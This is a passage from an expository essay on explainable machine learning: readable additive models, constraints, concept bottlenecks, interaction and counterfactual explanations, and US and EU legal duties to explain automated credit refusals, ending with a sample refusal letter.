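Companies could publish such records as impact statements, like those American agencies prepare on environmental effects, or keep them private until a lawsuit or an audit. European data protection law already requires private assessments when processing people's data is likely to put their rights at high risk. Selbst and Barocas admit that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records. Developers also write the records themselves and, like a language model, can give a justification in place of their actual reasons. Questioning the engineer under oath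 or requiring the records before anyone complains may help.

We may still learn little about how the world works from a pattern that passes all of these checks. Oh and Jin point out that reliability tests compare a model's predictions with what happened, while faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither test examines what produced the outcome. Claude adds 36 and 59 without carrying the 1 but gets the same answer, so a perfectly faithful account of its method would still be wrong about how people add on paper.

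Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest a hypothesis about the world, which then has to be tested using established theory, evidence from systems researchers already understand, or experiments. More accurate models and more faithful explanations would not remove this need. The borrower whose score fell can therefore accept that people who have just closed their last loan are riskier on average in FICO's data, without believing that repaying a loan makes anyone less reliable.

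## Can a model be built so that its true explanation makes sense?

A developer whose users reject a faithful explanation can also change the model. The lender could replace a large network with a few curves that applicants can read, or constrain the model so that the score never falls when income rises. A faithful explanation might then make sense to applicants, but the new model would still have to predict well.

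### Curves for single inputs and pairs

Caruana and colleagues took this route with their pneumonia records. Their readable non-linear model was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

g(prediction) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve that turns one input into points, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that turns two inputs into points. If the model predicts a quantity, g leaves it unchanged. If it predicts a probability p, g is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which lets the points add up to any number.

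One way to learn a curve is to place a row of fixed positions, called knots, along the range of an input and adjust the curve's height at each knot to reduce the model's errors. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, describe the usual penalty for bends. For every three neighbouring heights it adds

(third − 2 × second + first)²

Heights of 2, 4 and 6 lie on a straight line and receive no penalty, while heights of 2, 6 and 4 receive a penalty of 36. The penalty favours straight lines, much as people do, but clear enough data will outweigh it. Another program, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds each curve from many small decision trees, correcting one input's curve at a time. Surfaces work the same way with two inputs. A model with 23 inputs has 253 possible pairs, so developers often keep only the most useful ones.

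The reader gets a graph for every curve and a heat map for every surface. To explain a prediction about one person, they look up that person's points and add them. The graphs are the whole model, so this explanation leaves nothing out.

The two drugs that are harmful only when taken alone show why the surfaces matter. Patients who take drug A have an average score of 25, and so do patients who don't. The same is true of drug B. The best additive model therefore gives both drugs zero points and predicts 25 for everyone. One pairwise term removes the error:

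| | No drug | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct score** | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| **Best additive fit** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Pairwise term** | −15 | +15 | +15 | −15 |

A doctor can see from the last row that either drug alone raises the risk and that the two together do not. The same scores also equal 10, plus 30 for A, plus 30 for B, minus 60 for both. The graph for drug A shows 30 points of harm in this version and none in the first. Both versions describe the same model exactly, so a doctor who looks at the graph for A without the surface can still misjudge the drug's effect.

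Real graphs are often harder to read than this. Koike argues that the surfaces in such models have contours too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their curves bend sharply where there are no data.

Koike's alternative allows each surface only one smooth hill or valley. For one passenger on the *Titanic*, the model starts at −0.01, and its three surfaces add 0.01 points for class and sex, −2.01 for age and class, and 0.10 for sex and travelling with family. The total is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of survival. The reader can see that the surface for age and class accounts for nearly all of the total.

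The simpler shapes make the models somewhat less accurate. On bicycle-hire data, pairwise terms cut the EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, presumably because the hour affects hire differently on working days and at weekends. Koike's model, with 15 surfaces, had an error of 66.0. On census income data, pairwise terms hardly improved the EBM's accuracy.

### Forbidding reversals

A monotonic constraint prevents a curve from ever falling, or from ever rising. Suppose four groups of 100 borrowers each, ordered from lowest income to highest, default at rates of 12, 9, 10 and 6 per cent. If the developer requires that risk never rise with income, the closest fit replaces both the 9 and the 10 with 9.5. The two middle groups differed by only one default, so the constraint has probably removed noise.

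The same constraint can remove a real decline from the model. For example, the fitness score hours × (10 − hours) falls after 5 hours of training. If athletes are spread evenly over whole hours from 0 to 10, the closest curve that never falls matches the true scores up to 2 hours and is 17.5 from 3 hours on. The new model therefore predicts a score of 17.5 for an athlete who trains for 10 hours, but the true score is 0. Its explanation, that more training never hurts, is faithful to the model and matches what many people expect, but it is wrong about athletes.

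Developers can look for such damage by comparing the model's accuracy on new data with and without the constraint. The borrowers' constraint should not reduce accuracy, while the athletes' constraint would reduce it a lot. But the comparison can mislead. A constraint that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would make a model less accurate on the records of any hospital that treats asthma patients urgently, but a hospital may need that constraint when deciding whom to send home.

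### Choosing among equally accurate models

Making a model readable need not reduce its accuracy if many models fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four views of the same murder. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that developers should use it to choose a model that people can follow.

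Their main example uses data that FICO released for a competition on explaining black-box models. The task is to use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether they will default on a loan. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both readable and accurate. But seven types of model had average accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent, and a readable one had the highest. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72 per cent.

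The models relied on different facts. The table shows how much the loss, a measure of error, rose for three models when the researchers scrambled one input.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

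A lender could choose between equally accurate models partly by whether their reasons make sense. This differs from choosing the most plausible explanation of a fixed model, because the chosen reasons actually determine the decisions. But the choice also affects who gets a loan. Two models that are each right about 73 per cent of applicants could disagree about as many as 54 per cent of them, if they were never wrong about the same applicant.

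There is also a mathematical argument that some accurate models are likely to be simple. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, any large enough region of accurate models must contain a simple one. In the same way, if no point in a town is more than a mile from a bus stop, any circle centered in the town with a one-mile radius contains a stop. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, sets out conditions under which the argument holds.

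*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set of accurate models is often large. When people with identical records can have different outcomes, a model's measured error varies more from one sample to the next. Complex models then tend to fit accidents of the training data, so analysts use simpler models, a larger share of which perform close to the best. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests checking whether very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset. If they do, a simple model may well match them.

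Rudin encountered this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, as she recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). But power engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data. Fixing them improved the model's accuracy.

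A simple model can still be what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive, meaning that people can't make sense of the relationships it relies on. For example, every readable model trained on the pneumonia records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Choosing among equally accurate models can remove a strange pattern like this only if at least one of them lacks it.

### What readable models cost

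"Equally accurate" usually allows for a small loss. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1 to 3 per cent of accuracy as a typical tolerance. Whether readable models stay within that tolerance depends on the data and on the models they are compared with.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks models on 51 datasets of real prediction tasks, selected from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, where a model with a 400-point lead over another should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026). The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed model's, as defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

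| Model | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, many combined decision trees | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, readable graphs | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% |

XGBoost, a standard black-box method, should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but the two are similarly far from the best. Other comparisons also put readable models close to black-box methods. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs with a few well-chosen interactions ranked above XGBoost on a different collection of datasets. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, the pairwise model of Dimitriadis and colleagues ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories.

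The newest pretrained models are far ahead of both. Kumo-Tabular's lead implies about 70 wins for every loss against the EBM. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they can't. These results count against that claim for tabular data in general, but they don't refute the mathematical argument, which depends on how noisy the data are and which complex models the simple ones can approximate. Still, a lender can no longer assume that a readable model will match the best available one.

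Smooth curves may have an advantage on unfamiliar cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of the data from training and tested models on those regions. On 18 of the 22 datasets in their final comparison, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees. The average advantage was large, but two datasets accounted for more than half of it.

All these results concern tabular data, where each input usually has its own meaning. Rudin treats images and language as a separate case. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that makes many models equally good, and complex networks dominate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some image networks designed to be interpretable were as accurate as unconstrained ones. But these were still complex networks with a readable part, so their accuracy isn't evidence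 that a simple model would be enough.

### Human concepts inside a network

A curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to anyone. A concept bottleneck model therefore works in two stages. The first turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and the second predicts the answer from those scores:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier might first score an image for concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", then use those scores to choose a species. If it chooses using a weighted sum of the scores, the reader can see how much each concept contributed. Training it requires examples labeled with the concepts as well as the species.

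The concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates this with a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. As an invented example, suppose the first concept is absent from two pictures, and the model scores it 0.1 in the picture where the second concept is also absent and 0.4 in the one where the second is present. A reader would take both scores to mean "absent", but the difference between them reveals the answer.

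Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks. But the model then loses any useful information that the named concepts do not cover.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leaky models can still be useful. It tests a model with 500 unlabelled values alongside its 22 concepts and finds that, by traditional measures, the model uses the concepts much as a non-leaky model does. Even a partial explanation is informative, and experts often explain only part of their reasoning. But if the missing part contains a strange pattern, the explanation will make the model look more sensible than it is.

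The company Guide Labs has built a bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it scores each possible next token as an exact sum of three parts. One comes from about 33,000 named concepts, another from roughly three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and the third is a remainder that nobody interprets. They report that

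(named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + remainder) = 0.876

using the absolute size of each part. Contributions of 4, 3 and 1 would give about this figure, but so would 1, 6 and 1. It therefore does not show how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts explain. Leaving out the remainder would have raised the figure to 1, but in a smaller trial this made the model perform so much worse that the developers kept it.

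Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In more controlled comparisons, adding concepts had a small effect that did not grow with the size of the model. Naming part of a language model's workings may therefore reduce its performance only modestly, but the effect of naming all of them is unknown.

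Developers can also ask people to mark the evidence in training examples and penalise the network for using anything else:

training loss = prediction error + penalty × attribution outside the marked evidence

Penalizing a network's attribution to a watermark during training can fail if the attribution is a slope, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose the output jumps when the watermark appears but is flat around the values for "present" and "absent". The slope is then zero in every training picture, so the penalty is zero too, although the watermark still changes the network's answer.

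In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used people's judgements of which pictures are alike instead of marked evidence. They trained one model to imitate these judgements, then used it to adjust other image models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar data. But a model can group a wolf with a husky, as people do, and still rely on different evidence from the evidence people use.

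### Experts who edit the model

When a model consists of graphs, experts can correct it by hand. Rudin and colleagues describe GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model. A doctor could use it to set the asthma curve to zero without retraining the model. Another tool, TimberTrek, displays many accurate decision trees, 1,365 in one example, so that users can look for one that fits what they know.

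Editing the curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining the model. Without that column, the model could learn the same pattern from a drug that most asthma patients take, and the drug's graph would look less suspicious. With both inputs present, the asthma curve will probably show most of the effect, and the doctor can remove it there. But if the two nearly always occur together, the effect may be split between their curves, and the doctor would have to check both.

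*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, called prototypes, and add up the similarities. The tool keeps the prototypes fixed and finds the sets of weights for them that would be nearly as accurate as the best. When a user removes a prototype, the tool finds one of these sets that gives that prototype no weight, or warns that none exists.

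To test the tool, Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares on the training pictures of 100 bird species, a different colour for each. They then asked 31 people without special training to remove the prototypes that had learned the squares. The participants removed an average of 81 in about 34 minutes, and the model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried the more common approach of penalising unwanted prototypes and retraining the final weights. The "removed" prototypes kept some of their weight, and this leftover weight grew in total as users removed more prototypes. A user would believe the strange pattern was gone while it still affected decisions. Their own tool avoids this by forcing the weight to exactly zero, though the remaining prototypes could in principle still pick up the same evidence.

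Their second test shows the opposite danger, that people may remove something the model needs. In a classifier for skin lesions, the researchers found ten prototypes that duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The tool warned them against removing the tenth, which also seemed unrelated to the lesion. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy dropped to 57.9 per cent.

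Most of the prototypes that looked wrong were therefore unnecessary, but one mattered a great deal. The drop in performance does not prove that this prototype reflects anything about disease, since the prototype could depend on a coincidental feature that appears in both the training and test pictures. But the expert at least learns from the warning that their belief conflicts with the data, which they might not learn from an ordinary editing tool.

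A constraint that looks harmless can do serious damage if it encodes a mistaken belief. Suppose a doctor insists that a large breakfast must never lower the predicted risk of diabetes. In the simplified glucose model, the best predictor that obeys this constraint ignores breakfast. It would give the two patients with readings of 135 the same prediction, although one almost certainly has diabetes and the other almost certainly does not. Its explanation would be faithful, and no doctor would find it odd. To catch such errors, developers could train a second predictor without the constraint and examine the patients on whom the two disagree most.

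## How can an explanation convey a complex pattern without simplifying it away?

Developers who keep an unconstrained model because its strange patterns improve its predictions still have to explain those patterns. An explanation can leave out many details, but it must keep what makes the pattern strange. For example, if two drugs are harmful only when taken together, the explanation must show that the harm comes from the combination. Attributing 20 points to each drug hides this.

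### Effects of combinations

An explanation can give the combination a number of its own. For two inputs, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

interaction = score with both − score with A alone − score with B alone + score with neither

This gives 50 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 40 for the drugs that are harmful only together, and 10 − 40 − 40 + 10 = −60 for the drugs that are harmful only alone.

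| | No drug | A | B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful only together** | 10 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| **Harmful only alone** | 10 | +30 | +30 | −60 |

A doctor can work out all four scores in either model by adding the numbers that apply. If a patient on both drugs stops taking A, the doctor can get the right score in both models by subtracting A's own number and the number for the combination, but not by subtracting A's Shapley value.

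With more inputs, the interaction between two drugs can depend on the rest of the patient's record. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages it over every set of other inputs that could be present:

index for A and B = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S, A and B) − v(S and A) − v(S and B) + v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that excludes both A and B, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for Shapley values. This average can also hide interactions. Suppose drugs A and B have an interaction of +40 in patients who do not take a third drug and −40 in patients who do. The index is then 0, although the two drugs always interact. A list of interactions between pairs of inputs can mislead people about interactions among three inputs, just as Shapley values can mislead them about pairs, so it should come with a measure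 of how much of the model's behaviour the pairs leave unexplained.

The list of interactions also has to be short, because a model with 23 inputs has 253 pairs, 1,771 triples and more than 8 million combinations in all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few large interactions among about 1,000 inputs, where earlier methods could handle about 20. It hides many different selections of words from a language model and records how the output changes. It chooses the selections using the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which identify the few damaged bits in a long message.

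This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination. For example, if exactly one word in 1,000 mattered, ten tests that each hid about half the words could identify it, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 cases. The method depends on only a few interactions being large. When that holds, its explanations reproduce a model's outputs up to 20 per cent better than attributions to single words do.

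A later version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It assumes that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. The drugs that are harmful only when taken alone break this assumption, because neither has any effect on average. Both papers mainly measured how well the explanations matched the model, not whether people understood them. A reader who can follow about four interacting variables will presumably gain more from three well-chosen pairs than from thirty.

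### Individual curves and regions

Analysts often chart how a model's average output changes as one input varies. If drugs A and B are each harmful only when taken without the other, and half of all patients take B, the chart for A is a flat line at 25.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2015), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed drawing a separate line for each person. The line climbs from 10 to 40 for half of the patients and falls from 40 to 10 for the other half. The crossing lines show that A matters and that its effect depends on something else, but they do not identify what it depends on.

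Regional methods search for that something else. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) starts with everyone's lines and tries out ways of dividing people into two groups. It keeps the division that makes the lines within each group most alike, then tries to divide each group again. In the drug example, A changes the score by +30 for some patients and −30 for others, so the average squared distance from the mean change is 900. Dividing the patients by sex leaves it at 900, while dividing them by whether they take B reduces it to 0. The doctor can then read the result in two sentences:

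- For patients who do not take B, drug A raises the score by 30.
- For patients who take B, drug A lowers the score by 30.

People can learn rules of this kind, as the firefighters did for forest fires and back burns. FICO's rule could also have two parts, one for borrowers with another instalment loan open and one for borrowers without one.

A search that makes one division at a time can miss a pattern involving three inputs. Suppose drug A raises the score by 30 in patients who take exactly one of drugs B and C, and lowers it by 30 in everyone else. If equal numbers of patients take each combination, dividing them by B or C alone leaves both effects equally common in each group. Neither division helps, so the program stops. It should therefore report how much A's effect still varies within each final group. "A adds 30 points, give or take 2" is a safe summary, but "A adds nothing, give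 or take 30" is a reason to look further.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one change that would have altered the output. If the model is non-linear, the reader still has to guess what a larger change would do. For example, the athlete who trains for 2 hours a week scores 16 on the fitness model, hours × (10 − hours). If the athlete needs a score of 21, the explanation with the smallest change is to train for 3 hours. Someone who expects more training to keep raising the score might train for 9 hours to be safe, and would score 9.

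A range prevents this mistake. Every value from 3 to 7 hours gives a score of at least 21, so the explanation can use the range "between 3 and 7 hours". Readers can see from the upper limit that the curve changes direction, without needing a graph or a formula.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges on 236 online workers. The workers estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten facts, such as living area and year of construction, with help from a model that was good but far from perfect. One group saw only the model's estimate. The others also saw one of three explanations: SHAP values, a single set of changes that would have lowered the estimate by €50,000, or ranges of such changes.

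In the first 20 trials, people who saw ranges estimated the true prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. In the last 30 trials, participants could make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model, and their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on their accuracy. People who had seen ranges chose the model more often. The other two kinds of explanation had no clear effect on either measure.

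In half of these last trials, the researchers hid three of the ten facts, and the effect on reliance disappeared. Everyone handed most decisions to the model, whether or not they had seen explanations. People who know they are missing information may need no other reason to rely on a machine.

Of the three kinds of explanation that Röber and colleagues tested, only ranges did significantly better than no explanation. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that ranges are superior for understanding. In separate trials where the model's estimate was hidden, people who had seen ranges were no better than anyone else at predicting it. Their better price estimates may therefore have come from staying closer to the model's figure, which was usually more accurate than their own.

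A single range is also inadequate when there is more than one way to change the result. In the model where each drug is harmful only when taken alone, a patient who takes only drug A has a score of 40. Stopping A would lower the score to 10, and so would adding B. No single range contains both answers, so an explanation that gives only one range omits half of the pattern.

### Letting people test the model

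A developer can let people change the inputs themselves instead of choosing which changes to describe. Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), with 199 people and an algorithm for university admissions. Some people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others saw how the algorithm worked inside. Both approaches helped people understand the algorithm, and the interactive one helped more but took longer. Neither affected how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions.

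That result suits anyone who wants explanations to inform people rather than persuade them, but better understanding does not guarantee better decisions. In a 2021 study by Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people given interactive explanations thought an AI's help was more useful but performed little better. The researchers suspect that the explanations can reinforce people's biases, because users test the inputs they already think are important.

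Testing one input at a time also misses interactions. Suppose drugs A and B each raise a patient's score from 10 to 40 when taken alone, but leave it at 10 when taken together. For a patient on both, if a doctor removes either drug from the input, the score rises to 40. The doctor may conclude that the patient needs both drugs, but removing both would also give 10. A good tool would have already searched for large interactions and would suggest testing the removal of both.

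An explanation can also start short and let people ask for more. Springer and Whittaker recommended this in *Progressive Disclosure* (2019) after finding that detailed running feedback distracted people and disrupted the simple rules they had formed about how a system worked. Students in Kizilcec's study also responded better to a description of the grading method alone than to one with all the individual marks.

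Springer and Whittaker suggest that the first stage might even hide possible errors while people are learning. That would be a bad idea for a loan or a diagnosis, because many people never open the second stage. The first stage can be short and still include the complication. "These two drugs are risky only in combination" is no harder to read than "Drug A: 20, drug B: 20", and a reader who stops there has learned nothing false.

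### Correcting the expectation

All these methods describe the model without focusing on what the reader already believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start from those beliefs in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They studied machines that plan a series of actions, and they assume that a plan looks wrong to someone because that person understands the task differently.

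In their example, a robot has to carry an object to another place. It picks up the object, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the object down. An observer who does not know that the robot cannot drive with its arm out thinks tucking it in is unnecessary. A full description of the robot would include this fact, along with many that the observer already knows or does not need. The program instead searches for the smallest set of corrections to the observer's picture of the robot that would make the plan the best one available. Here, the fact about the arm is the only correction needed.

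Someone given only the shortest correction may later learn another fact that makes the plan look wrong again, so Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that no further fact about the robot can overturn. They tested their methods on standard planning problems, not on people.

The same idea would shorten an explanation of FICO's rule. Most borrowers already expect missed payments to lower a score and falling balances to raise it, so the explanation only needs to add that people with no open instalment loan have been riskier than people who have nearly repaid one. Listing every factor in the score would make this fact harder to notice among the ones they already expect.

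However, the program needs information about what its reader believes. A developer could ask a sample of users to predict the model's outputs, then explain the cases most of them get wrong. Without such data, the best first guess is probably that readers expect a rising straight line.

Reconciliation also works differently when the disagreement is about the world. The observer has no reason to doubt what the robot's makers say about its arm, but a borrower can accept that FICO's model treats closed loans as a risk and still think the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that an explanation derived from the model alone cannot settle whether it is wrong. The borrower needs to see what later happened to people the pattern applied to and to similar people it did not apply to.

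A useful track record would come from cases the model did not learn from. It would give plain counts, since people in Lombrozo's experiments largely gave up a mistaken preference once she had done the calculation for them. It would also include the conditions under which the pattern held. The asthma pattern would have an excellent record in any hospital that treats asthma patients urgently, and a doctor who saw only the numbers might send such a patient home. It would be much safer to say that patients with asthma died less often and that nearly all patients with asthma were in intensive care.

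### Teaching the pattern

People may be able to learn a pattern that is real but strange. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal values that separated the moves it chose from inferior alternatives. They kept patterns that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also kept only patterns that could be taught, which they tested by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the pattern and checking that it then did better on new positions. For each remaining pattern, they collected positions that illustrated it strongly.

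Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Afterwards they saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, with no explanation in words, and then tried new positions illustrating the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

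All four grandmasters improved, but each set contained only about 12 to 16 positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra position. No comparison group practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the second set being easier. A move counted as right if AlphaZero chose it, so the grandmasters may have learned what kinds of moves AlphaZero generally chooses without grasping the particular pattern. Nobody tested whether they later won more games.

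The grandmasters were also unusually well prepared. A grandmaster can work out why an odd move succeeds, and in chess it is clear whether it does. Few people could learn a credit-scoring pattern from a dozen cases, since even a good prediction about a borrower may turn out wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that well-chosen examples can convey a pattern that nobody has managed to put into words. This approach might suit radiologists, who already learn partly from collections of images.

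### What lenders must tell applicants

A person who is refused a loan gets only a letter, not a series of examples to learn from. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. According to Selbst and Barocas, Congress wanted the reasons to teach applicants how to improve their chances and to discourage lenders from discriminating.

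The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score to disclose the actual reasons, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender may not omit any principal reason. American law therefore requires a faithful reason even when a different one would be easier to believe.

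The law requires little detail, however. Under the commentary, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The missing direction can matter a great deal when a score is non-linear. Under the old scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, an applicant with two years at an address got 27 points, while one who had just moved in got 39. An applicant who read "length of residence" would almost certainly assume that a newcomer would have scored lower.

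The commentary also suggests that a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works well when each factor has its own points. When factors interact, the lender first has to choose how to divide their joint effect, and the common attribution methods can divide it differently. Even a simple scoring system can produce an unhelpful list. Taylor imagined one with eight factors in which an applicant who fell one point short could receive all eight as principal reasons. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

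The CFPB's sample form offers 24 reasons, and lenders may be tempted to tick the nearest one. Someone whose score fell after closing a last loan might receive "limited credit experience", which sounds sensible but is false. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they may not rely on the form's reasons when these do not accurately identify the real ones. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including an earlier circular on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the commentary contains the same basic requirement and remains in place.

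Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer barred lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. If a notice accurately names a strange input that mostly harms one racial group, the applicant now has fewer grounds to challenge the use of that input. This is one of three main changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which concerns notices. Two organisations sued over all three on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

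Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### What European law adds

European law requires an explanation of an automated decision to do more than list factors. An Austrian, known in court papers as CK, was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's credit as poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

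The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, according to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The ECJ suggests that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company also cannot refuse simply because its method is a trade secret. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, explains that the company may have to show the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

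Companies have reason to take these duties seriously. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a company €492,000 in a case about automated decisions (discussed by the law firm Clyde & Co in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*, 2025). The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a new scoring model and a free account where people can see their data and current score. PwC Legal links these reforms to concerns that grew after the CJEU's rulings.

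The EU has been considering simplifying Article 22, its data protection rule on automated decisions, but it is also strengthening the rules for particular industries (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2026). Since 20 November 2026, the new Consumer Credit Directive has required lenders that assess people automatically to explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including its logic and risks.

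### A letter that gives the odd reason

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant mainly because she has just repaid her only instalment loan. The letter below uses invented figures and is meant to meet both the American demand for the actual reason and the European demand for an explanation she can use.

> We have refused your loan application because a computer program scored it at 608 points, and we lend to people who score 620 or more. The main reasons are that you have no open instalment loan, because you repaid your car loan in August, and that you are using 62 per cent of your credit card limits. We do not treat repayment as a fault, but among past customers with records similar to yours, 6 in 100 of those who had just closed their only instalment loan later fell seriously behind on a new one, compared with 4 in 100 of those who still owed a small amount. We check these figures each year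 against new customers, but we do not know the cause of the difference. You would have scored 626 with between 1 and 20 per cent of your car loan left to pay, 622 with card balances between 5 and 30 per cent of your limits, and 631 with both. If you had another instalment loan open, repaying the car loan would not have lowered your score. Taking out a new loan now would not have the same effect as a small remaining balance, because you would owe nearly all of it. We enclose the data we used. If you disagree with the decision, you can tell us if any of the data is wrong or if it leaves out something about your situation, and a member of staff with the power to change the decision will review your application.

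An American lender could meet the basic duty to give reasons with only the second paragraph. The lender would also have to include a standard notice about equal credit rights and, if it had used a credit report, further disclosures. Quoting the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score would not be enough, because the commentary requires the reasons for the lender's own decision.

The rest of the letter uses the methods above. It corrects one expectation, about repaid loans, and leaves alone the factor that most applicants would accept. The ranges keep her from concluding that any open loan would help. The two changes would gain 18 and 14 points separately but only 23 together, an interaction of −9, which the letter conveys by giving the combined score. The lender would get these scores by rerunning the model with the changed data, not by subtracting attributions.

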